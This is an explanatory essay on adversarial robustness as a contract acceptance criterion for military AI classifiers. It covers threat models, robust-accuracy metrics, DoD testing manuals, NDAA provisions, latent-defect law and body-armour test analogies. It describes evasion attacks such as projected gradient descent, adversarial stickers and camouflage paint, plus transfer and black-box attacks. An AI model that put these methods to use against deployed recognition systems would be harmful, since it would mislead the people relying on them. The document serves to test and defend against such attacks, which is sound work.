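# Adversarial robustness as an acceptance criterion for military AI

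## What an acceptance criterion is and how attacks on AI are measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep giving correct outputs while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the problem of such attacks back to 1988, and to work in 2004 on getting past the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective method for fooling neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most image recognition today.

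Armed forces now want to buy systems built on such networks, for example to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs, and they expect an enemy to interfere. No test could settle whether a system meets a contract that says only "this system withstands attack". The contract has to define "withstands" with a number, and that number depends on which attacker the tester assumes.

### Requirement, test and acceptance

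Suppose an air force wants software to name the type of vehicle in a drone photograph. A requirement states what the system must do, in this case name vehicles correctly. A threshold is the worst measured value that still counts as a pass, say 90% of vehicles correct. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, illustrates a threshold with a machine that reads handwritten addresses. If an error rate above 5% costs the mail service more than the machine saves, 5% is the threshold, and a buyer has no reason to prefer one machine over another when both have higher error rates than that.

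Developmental testing checks a system against its specification while engineers are still building it, early enough to fix what fails. Operational testing checks whether the people who will use the system can do their job with it, under conditions as close to real use as the testers can manage. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of expert advice to the Department of the Air Force, says that developmental testing should measure performance on data the developers held back, and that operational testing should show how the field environment affects that performance.

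Acceptance is the buyer's decision to take the delivered system as fulfilling the contract. Payment normally depends on it, and a buyer who finds a fault afterwards has less leverage. An acceptance criterion is a condition, stated in advance, that the system must meet to be accepted. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives three typical forms for robustness: a minimum accuracy, a maximum permitted change in the output, or a maximum probability of error.

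The procedure for measuring ordinary accuracy is well understood. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a federally funded research centre, described it for the Department of Defense. An evaluator independent of the developer keeps a set of labelled examples that the developer has never seen, runs the delivered model on them and counts the errors. Testing against deliberate attack also requires someone to decide what the attacker will do to those examples.

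### How an evasion attack works

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. An image classifier, for example, uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each class, then outputs the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the answer is wrong. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

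The standard version is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker raises the loss, moves all pixels a small step in the harmful direction, trims back any pixel that has strayed too far from its original value, and repeats. In symbols, with $x$ the image, $y$ its true label, $\delta$ the accumulated change, $L$ the loss of model $f$ and $\alpha$ the step size:

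$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\big)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. A common value in research is 8/255, meaning that no colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by more than 8. A person usually still sees the original picture.

Attackers in the field can rarely edit an image's pixels, so they change the object in front of the camera. NIST's examples include black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and printed glasses frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or be identified as someone else. These changes are harder to design because they have to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting, but they can be plainly visible.

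### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is the set of assumptions about the attacker under which a test result holds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a well-known guide to testing defences, divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a contract, it helps to split capabilities into access and budget.

An attacker can aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts an untargeted attack as successful if the model's answer on the altered input differs from the true label $y$, and a targeted attack if the answer equals a label $y^*$ that the attacker picked beforehand. Often only some errors matter. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may worry about malicious programs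 classified as harmless but hardly at all about the reverse. A buyer of the vehicle classifier would have to specify whether mistaking a tank for a truck counts the same as mistaking a truck for a tank.

An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from complete to nearly none. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full details, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and must infer from them which changes help. A transfer attack needs even less contact with the target. The attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and reuses the resulting images on the target, because images that fool one network often fool another.

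The most contested choice in measuring attacks is how much the attacker is assumed to know. The National Academies committee found that existing research mostly considers attacks needing unimpeded access to the model, and judged these "unlikely to be practical" against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary protections. But it also acknowledged that such attacks may succeed if they are developed on a more accessible model and transferred. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the defence works. They add that robustness to a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, implies robustness to a black-box attacker, who does not, but not the reverse. For acceptance, their position looks stronger. The white-box test is feasible because the buyer can demand the weights, and a pass remains valid if the model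 leaks or an enemy recovers a crashed drone. The drawback is that a buyer may reject a system that would have done well against the enemy it actually meets.

Access covers what the attacker can change and observe. Some black-box attackers see a confidence score for each class. Others see only the final label, which slows their search for an input that fools the model. Some attackers can alter the digital image, while others can only paint the vehicle in it.

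An attacker's budget is how much they may change and how much effort the search may take. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort as a separate component of capability, alongside knowledge and limits on the perturbation. Limits on effort go out of date. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that it was not unusual for black-box attacks to need over 100,000 queries, while in 2025 NIST reported that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. These figures come from different attacks and settings, so their ratio means little, but a clause capping the attacker at 1,000 queries would have looked strict in 2019 and does not now.

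The meaning of a limit on distortion size also depends on the resolution of the image. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to four resolutions, trained separate classifiers on each, and measured the smallest distortion that fooled them on 90% of images. They defined distortion as the average of the squared pixel changes. For one undefended classifier of vegetable seeds, that average was about ten times smaller at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64, which makes the typical change to a pixel about three times smaller. A supplier who fits a higher-resolution camera may therefore make the system easier to fool under the same distortion limit.

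Pixel budgets also miss most of what a real opponent could do, as Carlini and colleagues admit. They defend these budgets by arguing that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, though passing proves little about those conditions. If they are right, failing a pixel-budget test is a good reason for a buyer to reject a system, but passing is only a weak reason to accept it.

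### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy, attack success rate

Let a test set hold $N$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$. Write $f(x_i)$ for the model's answer and $A(x_i)$ for the image after the attack, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model gets right:

$$\text{CA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

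Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model gets right before the attack and still gets right under it:

$$\text{RA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(A(x_i))=y_i]$$

Attack success rate, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define it, covers only the images that the model got right to begin with:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(A(x_i))\neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

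The three quantities then fit together as RA = CA × (1 − ASR).

That denominator is a convention, and not all researchers follow it. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of physical attacks on radar target recognition, also divides by the number of correctly classified targets, but its main result is an average over target classes, so rare and common classes count equally. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by the total number of test samples. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that some papers count any change of answer as a success, whether or not the original answer was right. Taken literally, that rule would count an attack as successful even if it corrected the model's mistake.

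In an invented example, a supplier delivers the vehicle classifier under a contract, and the buyer tests it on 1,000 images. With no attack, it classifies 900 correctly, a clean accuracy of 90%. The buyer then runs three attacks with the same pixel budget, varying only what the attacker knows and can access.

| Invented attacker | Images still right | Robust accuracy | Success rate, out of the 900 | Success rate, out of all 1,000 |
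|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a substitute model | 810 | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Black-box, 1,000 queries per image | 700 | 70% | 22.2% | 20% |
| White-box | 360 | 36% | 60% | 54% |

A robustness figure is incomplete without a stated threat model. Two suppliers can both truthfully advertise a classifier as "70% robust", but if one classifier scored 70% against a white-box attacker and the other against a weaker attacker, the first is far harder to fool.

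The attack success rate also depends on which images are counted. Suppose the contract caps it at 21% and specifies the black-box attacker. The classifier passes if the rate is calculated over all 1,000 images (20%) and fails if it is calculated over the 900 that were classified correctly before the attack (22%). Counting every wrong answer under attack, including the 100 images it already got wrong, gives 30%. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks, uses success rate instead of robust accuracy because robust accuracy mixes a model's resistance to attack with its ordinary competence. It notes that one equals 100% minus the other only when the model has perfect clean accuracy. Separating the two suits research, but a buyer needs the combined measure. A classifier with 50% clean accuracy and a 10% attack success rate looks sturdy, yet it identifies only 45% of vehicles correctly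 under attack. For acceptance, it is safer to use robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy.

The threat model defines what all of these measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), work mostly from Microsoft Research, notes that researchers routinely rank AI systems by success rates that rest on different assumptions about the attack, and likens this to ranking two drugs by three-year survival for one and two-year survival for the other. The paper is about language models, whose outputs have no true label to check against, so a human or a second model has to judge whether each attack succeeded, and the judge's errors affect the measured rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also warns against comparing results across threat models.

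Measuring robust accuracy by running attacks can also overstate it, which favours the seller. True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change produces an error. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so testers run the attacks they have and count any image those attacks fail to break as robust. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound, and a weak attack can leave it far above the true value. Testers can tighten the bound with an adaptive attack, which is designed against the particular defence being tested. For some models, mathematicians can also prove a certified radius, a size of change within which the answer cannot flip. Testers with several attacks should count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. If one attack breaks 200 images and another breaks a different 200, reporting only one attack leaves out half of the broken images.

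A single budget gives a single point. McCoppin and colleagues and MIT Lincoln Laboratory both recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the perturbation, to see how steeply performance falls and where it crosses the threshold. McCoppin and colleagues also compress the curve into one number, the area under it up to the point where accuracy first drops below the threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{EVP}(\tau)=\int_0^{D_\tau} a(\delta)\,d\delta$$

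Here $a(\delta)$ is accuracy at perturbation size $\delta$, and $D_\tau$ is the perturbation size at which accuracy crosses the threshold $\tau$. They found that a model trained against moderate perturbations scored better at $\tau$ = 70% than models trained against larger ones, whose gains all came where the classifier was already too inaccurate to be useful. Their suggested default threshold for ten classes is 25% accuracy, because they derive it from how far a classifier beats guessing. But they want the threshold to be based on the costs and benefits of the application, and 25% would be too low for anyone buying a vehicle classifier.

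### What a finite test can support

A test of $n$ cases gives an estimate, and a contract should allow for luck. Testers usually do this with a one-sided confidence bound. After $k$ passes in $n$ independent trials, the 95% lower bound on the true pass rate is the value $p_L$ at which a result of $k$ or more passes would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.05$$

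For the invented classifier's 700 passes in 1,000, $p_L$ is about 67.5%, so the buyer can be fairly confident that the true pass rate is at least 67%, but not that it is at least 70%. Demonstrating 70% at this level of confidence would take about 725 passes. A clause should therefore specify whether the threshold applies to the observed rate or to the bound, because that choice determines whether a borderline system is accepted.

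If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives $p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is about $3/n$ for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, and a claim that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent draws from one fixed distribution, with the same attack procedure throughout. Each part of that assumption can fail in a robustness test. MIT Lincoln Laboratory stresses that a larger sample reduces random error but does not correct the bias of a test set that misrepresents field conditions. A developer who has seen the test data can tune the model to it, and then the trials no longer represent new cases. If the tester prints one camouflage pattern and photographs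 it 1,000 times, the bound applies only to that pattern, because the test has sampled just one of the patterns an enemy might design.

The main difficulty is that an attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. This system would almost always pass the zero-failure test with a bound of three in a million. The bound would be correct for random inputs, but an attacker who had found the failing input could present it every time.

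## The Pentagon's testing rules for AI, and what acceptance means in a contract

The US Department of Defense tests weapons under its own written rules and buys them under contracts, and the tests and the contracts do not always cover the same things. Senior officials use the operational testers' report when they decide on full production. Acceptance is a narrower step, in which a contracting officer, or someone acting for one, confirms only that the delivered goods match the contract. If the contract does not require resistance to attack, a supplier can deliver a fully conforming system that the operational testers then quickly fool. A buyer who needs a robustness figure might look for one in the testing rules.

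### The operational-testing manual

The main text, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing traditionally means shooting at a real vehicle to see whether the crew would survive, or firing a weapon to see what it destroys. For AI, the manual extends the term to include attacks on the model.

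The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers the vehicle classifier. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. That gap has become more awkward because a January 2026 strategy, described by the law firm Holland & Knight in *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, calls for rapid experimentation with leading commercial models, many of which are generative.

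The Department of Defense manual first mentions adversarial robustness in section 3.1, as an example. Testers are to use science-based methods to evaluate a model's performance, "e.g., accuracy, precision, recall, robustness against adversarial inputs". Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. The glossary explains how to calculate accuracy, precision and recall, but has no entry for robustness. Section 4.1, which covers what a program's master test plan must contain, again names accuracy, precision and recall. Any further metrics depend on the individual system.

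The firmest language is in section 3.4, which states that live-fire testing "must" include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction, and must consider how attackers could reach the system's data, model and sensors. Poisoning means manipulating the data used to train or test a model, and interrogation means querying a system to obtain information from it. Evasion means roughly what it does in research. Counter-AI has no definition. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques, which describes ordinary data processing, whereas security researchers use the word for copying a model or its training data by querying it.

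Outside live-fire testing, the obligation is weaker. Under Section 3.2, tests of the model on its own "may" include its performance under adversarial attack. The neighbouring list of required tests, for the model integrated into the whole system, covers the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities but does not mention attacks.

### Withheld data, access to weights, and retesting

The Department of Defense manual distinguishes two kinds of test set. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set, so that both evaluate the model in the same way. The independent test set shares no examples with the training, validation or ordinary test data, and the developers never see it. Test organisations must reserve it for their own trials, with the help of a trusted agent whom the program manager appoints.

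Keeping the test data secret is a good defence against a supplier who tunes a model to the test, a problem that recurs with language-model defences. But secret photographs don't simulate an attacker. Under the manual, the independent set should allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs" and show robustness to changing operational and environmental conditions. Dust, unfamiliar terrain and a faulty sensor would meet that description. An opponent could instead search for a pattern of paint that defeats this particular classifier, and testers who want to measure that threat need a search procedure as well as secret data.

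Section 4.1.c comes closer to what such a search requires. Test organisations are to work with the program manager to "inform" contracts on access to the developer's computing environment, training data, training methods and models, including architectures and trained parameters. Testers who have the parameters can run a white-box attack, though the manual gives a different reason for obtaining them, which is to check the developer's own performance results. "Inform" is also weak wording. Other paragraphs are stricter, requiring the program manager to ensure that the test team can get the relevant datasets, the trained models and the associated data rights. A manager who signs a contract without those rights will struggle to comply later, because the manual binds the department's staff and the supplier owes only what the contract says.

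The same limit applies to retesting. Test plans must identify the metrics that testers will re-evaluate during service because of new sensors, new data or a "rapidly changing threat environment", and program managers must set criteria that trigger new testing after fielding. But if a retest in two years finds that a new attack has halved the classifier's robust accuracy, the manual does not oblige the supplier to fix the problem for free.

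### No pass mark and no defined attacker

The Department of Defense manual does not set a minimum robust accuracy, a perturbation budget, a number of queries or a level of attacker knowledge, nor does it require testers to adapt their attacks to the system's defences. Training and checking continue until the model reaches "the required performance metrics as defined during the requirements management process", so the people who write the requirement have to set any number.

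The manual reasonably omits a pass mark. It covers both missile defence and logistics software, and a single threshold for both would be meaningless because, as McCoppin and colleagues argued, thresholds depend on the costs and benefits of an application. The lack of a threat model is harder to defend. One program office could test the invented vehicle classifier with a transfer attack and get 81%, another could use a white-box attack and get 36%, and both could correctly report that they had included evasion in their tests. The manual would be considerably more useful if it required testers to state what the attacker knew, what they could access and what resources they had, without prescribing any of these.

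The wider rules come closest to describing an attacker in DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version requires testing that shows such weapons will function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". That is the right opponent to test against, but the directive covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it leaves open which countermeasures count as practicable. A supplier will say that an attack needing the model's weights is impracticable, and a cautious buyer will disagree because weights can leak.

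### The guidebook on developmental testing

The department's manuals state what programs must do, and its guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored cybersecurity information centre. The slides listed an instruction on developmental testing as a future document. Until one exists, the fullest treatment is *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025), which gives government test teams non-binding advice. It leaves the testing of generative AI to future releases.

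The Department of Defense guidebook notes that the contract determines what information the buyer and supplier share. Suppliers often regard training data and model details as trade secrets, so the guidebook recommends that testers tell the program manager how much each secret would slow testing or make it more expensive. It suggests asking for bids with different levels of data and intellectual-property sharing. Secrecy also raises robustness scores, because a buyer without the model's weights is restricted to weaker attacks. A buyer comparing bids would have to correct for the advantage this gives more secretive suppliers.

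The guidebook says requirements should be checkable at a price the program can afford, since small changes in conditions can produce large changes in an AI system's results. It warns against comparative requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans". A tester would have to ask whether that means the best human or the average one, and whether it refers to typical performance or the frequency of bad mistakes. "No easier to fool than a trained analyst" would have the same problem, with the added difficulty that attacks that fool a network often don't affect people.

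The Department of Defense guidebook also treats the use of AI as a design choice that should not appear as a military capability requirement. If programs follow this, the top-level requirement for the vehicle classifier would be to identify vehicles that an enemy is trying to disguise, and would not mention neural networks or pixel budgets. Engineers would have to derive the robustness number in the technical specification. The guidebook's discussion of mandatory requirements does not help them much. It places the new vulnerabilities that AI brings under survivability, with the expectation that they will be "primarily in the cyber domain", but painting a truck to fool the classifier is a physical attack.

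### Trading a shortfall against a surplus

Military requirements often set both a threshold, the minimum acceptable value, and an objective, a higher value the buyer would like. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense expects fuller measurement of AI systems to allow trades between "threshold shortfalls and objective exceedance", in which a system misses one threshold but exceeds the objective on another measure and still achieves the mission.

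This is sensible for weight against range, say, but it goes wrong for robustness. Suppose a contract sets thresholds of 90% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy, and the supplier delivers 95% and 60%. If the enemy attacks a share $q$ of the images, the classifier's overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times 0.95 + q\times 0.60,$$

while a system exactly at both thresholds would score $(1-q)\times 0.90 + q\times 0.70$. The difference is $0.05 - 0.15q$. The delivered system is better as long as the enemy attacks fewer than a third of the images, and worse above that. An engineer can estimate how often a vehicle will need its full range, but here the enemy chooses $q$, and has every reason to raise it after discovering that the attack works. A buyer who wants to allow trades elsewhere should probably keep robust accuracy out of them, unless the attack is expensive enough to keep $q$ low.

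### What has changed since

The guidebook's chapter on requirements assumes the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process through which the Joint Staff validated the armed services' requirements. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to shut that process down, which gave the services more freedom to write their own requirements. The chapter's advice on testability still applies, but its list of mandatory parameters belongs to the abandoned process. In May 2025 Hegseth had also cut the office that issued Manual 5000.101 to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, which leaves it few people to check whether programs follow the manual.

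The department, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, has added rules on related subjects. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports on Manual 5000.103, which took effect on 25 February 2026. The manual requires cyber testing throughout a system's life, formalises adversarial testing and makes the results part of decisions on production and fielding. It covers a system's ability to prevent, detect and recover from cyber events, so it applies more readily to the theft of a classifier's weights than to camouflage. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the previous national security memorandum on AI. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the new one as calling for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable and controllable". Neither document replaces Manual 5000.101 or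 provides the missing numerical threshold.

### What Congress has required

Congress sets defence policy each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others concern security and assessment.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), enacted on 18 December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, model extraction, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a language model reads). It must also address standards for testing and auditing that protect systems against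 "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The listed threats do not include evasion of an image classifier, though jailbreaks and prompt injection are closely related attacks on language models. A policy could arguably treat an altered image as unauthorised manipulation. Congress also asked for a report on the department's AI security practices by 31 August 2026.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary to write a security framework for AI contractors that covers supply-chain risks, data poisoning, theft and "adversarial tampering". The Secretary must then amend the defence supplement to the federal procurement rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework. This is the part of the act most likely to change suppliers' contracts. However, it measures risk by the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the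 technology, which is different from an enemy leaving the system alone and changing what its camera sees. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh security requirements against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so a demanding test would have to justify any delay it caused.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress) is the more promising provision for acceptance. It establishes a cross-functional team for AI model assessment and oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the team must develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. That framework would be the natural place for a common way of stating threat models. The Congressional Research Service also notes that Section 1507 of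 the act bars the Secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests without first giving Congress a specified certification.

A May 2026 subcommittee text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House Armed Services Committee) would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would also make the department update Directive 3000.09 with requirements for testing and "rapid revalidation" of AI systems that influence the use of force. Congress had not passed a final version by mid-November 2026, according to *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026).

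### Britain's directive

The British Ministry of Defence issued its counterpart, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022 and directs defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The principle relevant to acceptance is reliability, which requires systems to perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters" and the ministry to keep reviewing and testing those parameters as systems learn or move to new settings. The directive sets out who assesses the risks, who approves them, and what evidence a team must keep, but leaves each project to decide which parameters are acceptable. It does not set a robustness score or specify an attacker, so a British buyer is in much the same position as an American one.

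### What acceptance does in American law

Since none of these rules sets a number, the buyer's protection depends on the contract and on what happens after the buyer signs for the goods. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most US government purchases, has a standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, 52.246-2. Under its August 1996 text, acceptance is conclusive "except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or as otherwise provided" in the contract. If an exception applies, the government can demand correction or replacement at no extra charge, or recover a fair part of what it paid. Otherwise, it generally has to pay for the fix itself. The government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025, and agencies have put rewritten parts into effect through deviations, so the text in the particular contract governs.

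The regulation defines a latent defect as one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection could not have discovered. The government has to prove both conditions. Suppose the air force accepts the vehicle classifier in 2026 with a measured robust accuracy of 70%, and in 2028 researchers publish an attack that reduces it to 20%.

The air force would argue that the weakness existed at delivery, because the weights have not changed and the images that fool the classifier in 2028 would have fooled it then. The supplier would answer that a lock does not become defective because somebody invents a new way to pick it. Who is right depends largely on the wording of the requirement, because a defect here means a failure to meet the contract. If the contract required 70% accuracy against every pixel change within 8/255, the new attack shows that the system never complied, but if it required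 70% against three named attacks, the system did comply and has no latent defect.

The next question is what a reasonable inspection would have found. A flaw exposed by an attack that nobody had thought of in 2026 seems clearly hidden, but the supplier can respond that researchers had known since 2013 how easily neural networks are fooled, that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and that the air force had the weights and could have designed its own attack. Access to the weights therefore makes the acceptance test much stronger but weakens a later claim that the flaw was undiscoverable. The supplier's argument would be stronger still if the 2028 attack were only a longer search with a known method.

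No court or board of contract appeals appears to have published a ruling on whether weakness to an attack developed after acceptance is a latent defect. A buyer could reasonably argue before a tribunal that the weakness was already in the model's weights at acceptance if the contract covers every change to the input within a stated limit. The argument looks poor if the contract lists specific attacks instead. A buyer would be unwise to accept a system because of this argument.

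The other exceptions are narrower. A supplier who ran a successful attack in its own laboratory, concealed the result and certified the system as compliant may well have committed fraud. A gross mistake amounting to fraud is an error so serious that the buyer can undo acceptance without proving an intent to deceive. Both claims depend on knowing what the supplier's own tests found, which is another reason for the contract to give the buyer access to the test records.

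The words "as otherwise provided" are more useful, because they let the parties agree in advance on duties that outlast acceptance, for example through a warranty. The Pentagon has recently written such duties into its contract terms for language models. Under those terms, described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of apparently biased or untruthful output. The department treats compliance as a material contract term and can act against a vendor that fails to correct the problem. The manuals and statutes described here give contracting officers no equivalent language for a newly discovered attack.

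Current buying practice weakens the default protection further in two ways. Under the standard terms for commercial products, the government must use its rights after acceptance within a reasonable time, and before any substantial change in the item's condition that the defect itself did not cause. If an air force retrains the classifier on its own photographs after delivery, the supplier may argue that this was such a change. A software instruction effective 8 September 2026, described in *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* (Executive Gov), also makes "other transactions" one of the default routes for buying software. These agreements fall outside the ordinary procurement regulation, so the inspection clause applies only if the parties include it, and they must decide themselves when acceptance is final.

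## Body armour and Common Criteria: acceptance tests that name the attacker

Military buyers have long accepted body armour by testing it against a specified threat and a numerical standard. The rules for these tests once had much the same gap as the current rules for AI. In 2009 the DoD Inspector General found that the Army and the US Special Operations Command had written separate tests for the hard plates that soldiers wear in their vests. The tests differed in sample size, shot pattern and pass rules even for the same threat, so the department had no assurance of a standard level of protection. According to the National Research Council's expert review, *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012), the Army's tests used 27 plates, while Special Operations Command's used between 146 and 480.

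In April 2010 the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office later issued Manual 5000.101, replaced both tests with one protocol.

### Sixty plates for each threat

DOT&E's *Standardization of Hard Body Armor Testing* (2010) specifies how to test armour plates, but the services and Special Operations Command choose the projectile and its velocity in their own requirements documents. For each threat, testers shoot 60 plates twice each. Six are in ordinary condition, and the other 54 have first been treated in some way, such as being soaked in jet fuel or salt water, exposed to extreme heat or cold, or dropped.

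A plate fails if the bullet, or any fragment of the bullet or plate, goes through the plate and the soft armour behind it into a block of clay. The plate may also bulge inwards by no more than 44 mm, as measured in the clay. The 90% lower confidence bound on the probability of no penetration must be at least 0.9 for the first shot and 0.7 for the second. DOT&E calculates this bound by the same exact method that gave 67.5% for the invented vehicle classifier, but at 90% confidence instead of 95%.

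The protocol also defines which shots count. Testers discard the result if the bullet flies faster than specified, and if it flies slower, they count the result only when the plate fails. A robustness test could use the same rules, discarding any altered image that exceeds the perturbation budget and counting any that succeeds with a smaller perturbation.

### The arithmetic of passing

The simplest plan allows no failures. Suppose a plate design stops exactly 90% of shots. The chance that it stops 22 in a row is

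$$0.9^{22}\approx 0.098$$

which is just under 10%. So 22 shots without a penetration give 90% confidence that the design stops at least 90%. With 21 shots the chance is 10.9%, which isn't quite enough. The Army's original helmet test, described in the National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014), required no penetrations in 20 shots, so it fell slightly short of this standard.

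The armour protocol instead uses 60 plates and tolerates two first-shot penetrations. The chance that a 90% design passes is

$$0.9^{60}+60(0.1)(0.9^{59})+1770(0.1^2)(0.9^{58})\approx 0.053$$

Tolerating a third would raise it to about 14%, above the 10% that the confidence level permits. A rule that lets some bullets through sounds laxer than a rule of no failures, but it is slightly harder for a marginal design to pass and much easier for a good one. The National Research Council worked out both risks:

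| Plan | A design that stops 90% passes | A design that stops 98% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 22 plates, no failures | 9.8% | 35.9% |
| 40 plates, one failure | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| 60 plates, two failures | 5.3% | 11.9% |

A design that stops 92% of shots meets the requirement but fails the 60-plate test 87% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, manufacturers have to build well above the threshold. The National Research Council thought this appropriate for soldiers' safety but warned that it encourages heavier plates, which tire soldiers and may lead some to leave them off. A supplier whose classifier has a true robust accuracy of 71% against a 70% threshold would also meet the requirement but probably fail a similar test, and should know that before bidding.

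The thresholds were partly negotiated. An earlier draft set the second-shot requirement at 0.8, and DOT&E lowered it to 0.7 after talks with the Army and Special Operations Command. The National Research Council also wanted a protocol that would not eliminate existing designs, because they had worked. As of 2010 the Army knew of no soldier killed by small-arms fire because an issued ceramic plate had failed. The council pointed out that this claim was carefully worded. It leaves out larger rounds, bombs and hits on unprotected parts of the body, and some casualties arrive without their armour. Even so, a buyer of a vehicle classifier has no comparable combat record from which to set a threshold.

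### How Common Criteria scores an attacker

An armour test assumes the enemy has a particular rifle, however hard it was to obtain. IT security evaluators have to consider how difficult an attack is, because someone with enough time and skill can break almost any product. Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories evaluate products such as smartcards. Its companion manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), rates attacks by the effort they take, which it calls attack potential.

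Under Common Criteria, whoever writes the product's security claims chooses in advance whether it should resist a Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High attacker. The evaluator then plays that attacker. At the lowest level, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses. At higher levels, the evaluator also works methodically through the design documents and reads conference papers and university theses for ideas. The evaluation is adaptive in that the attacks depend on the product.

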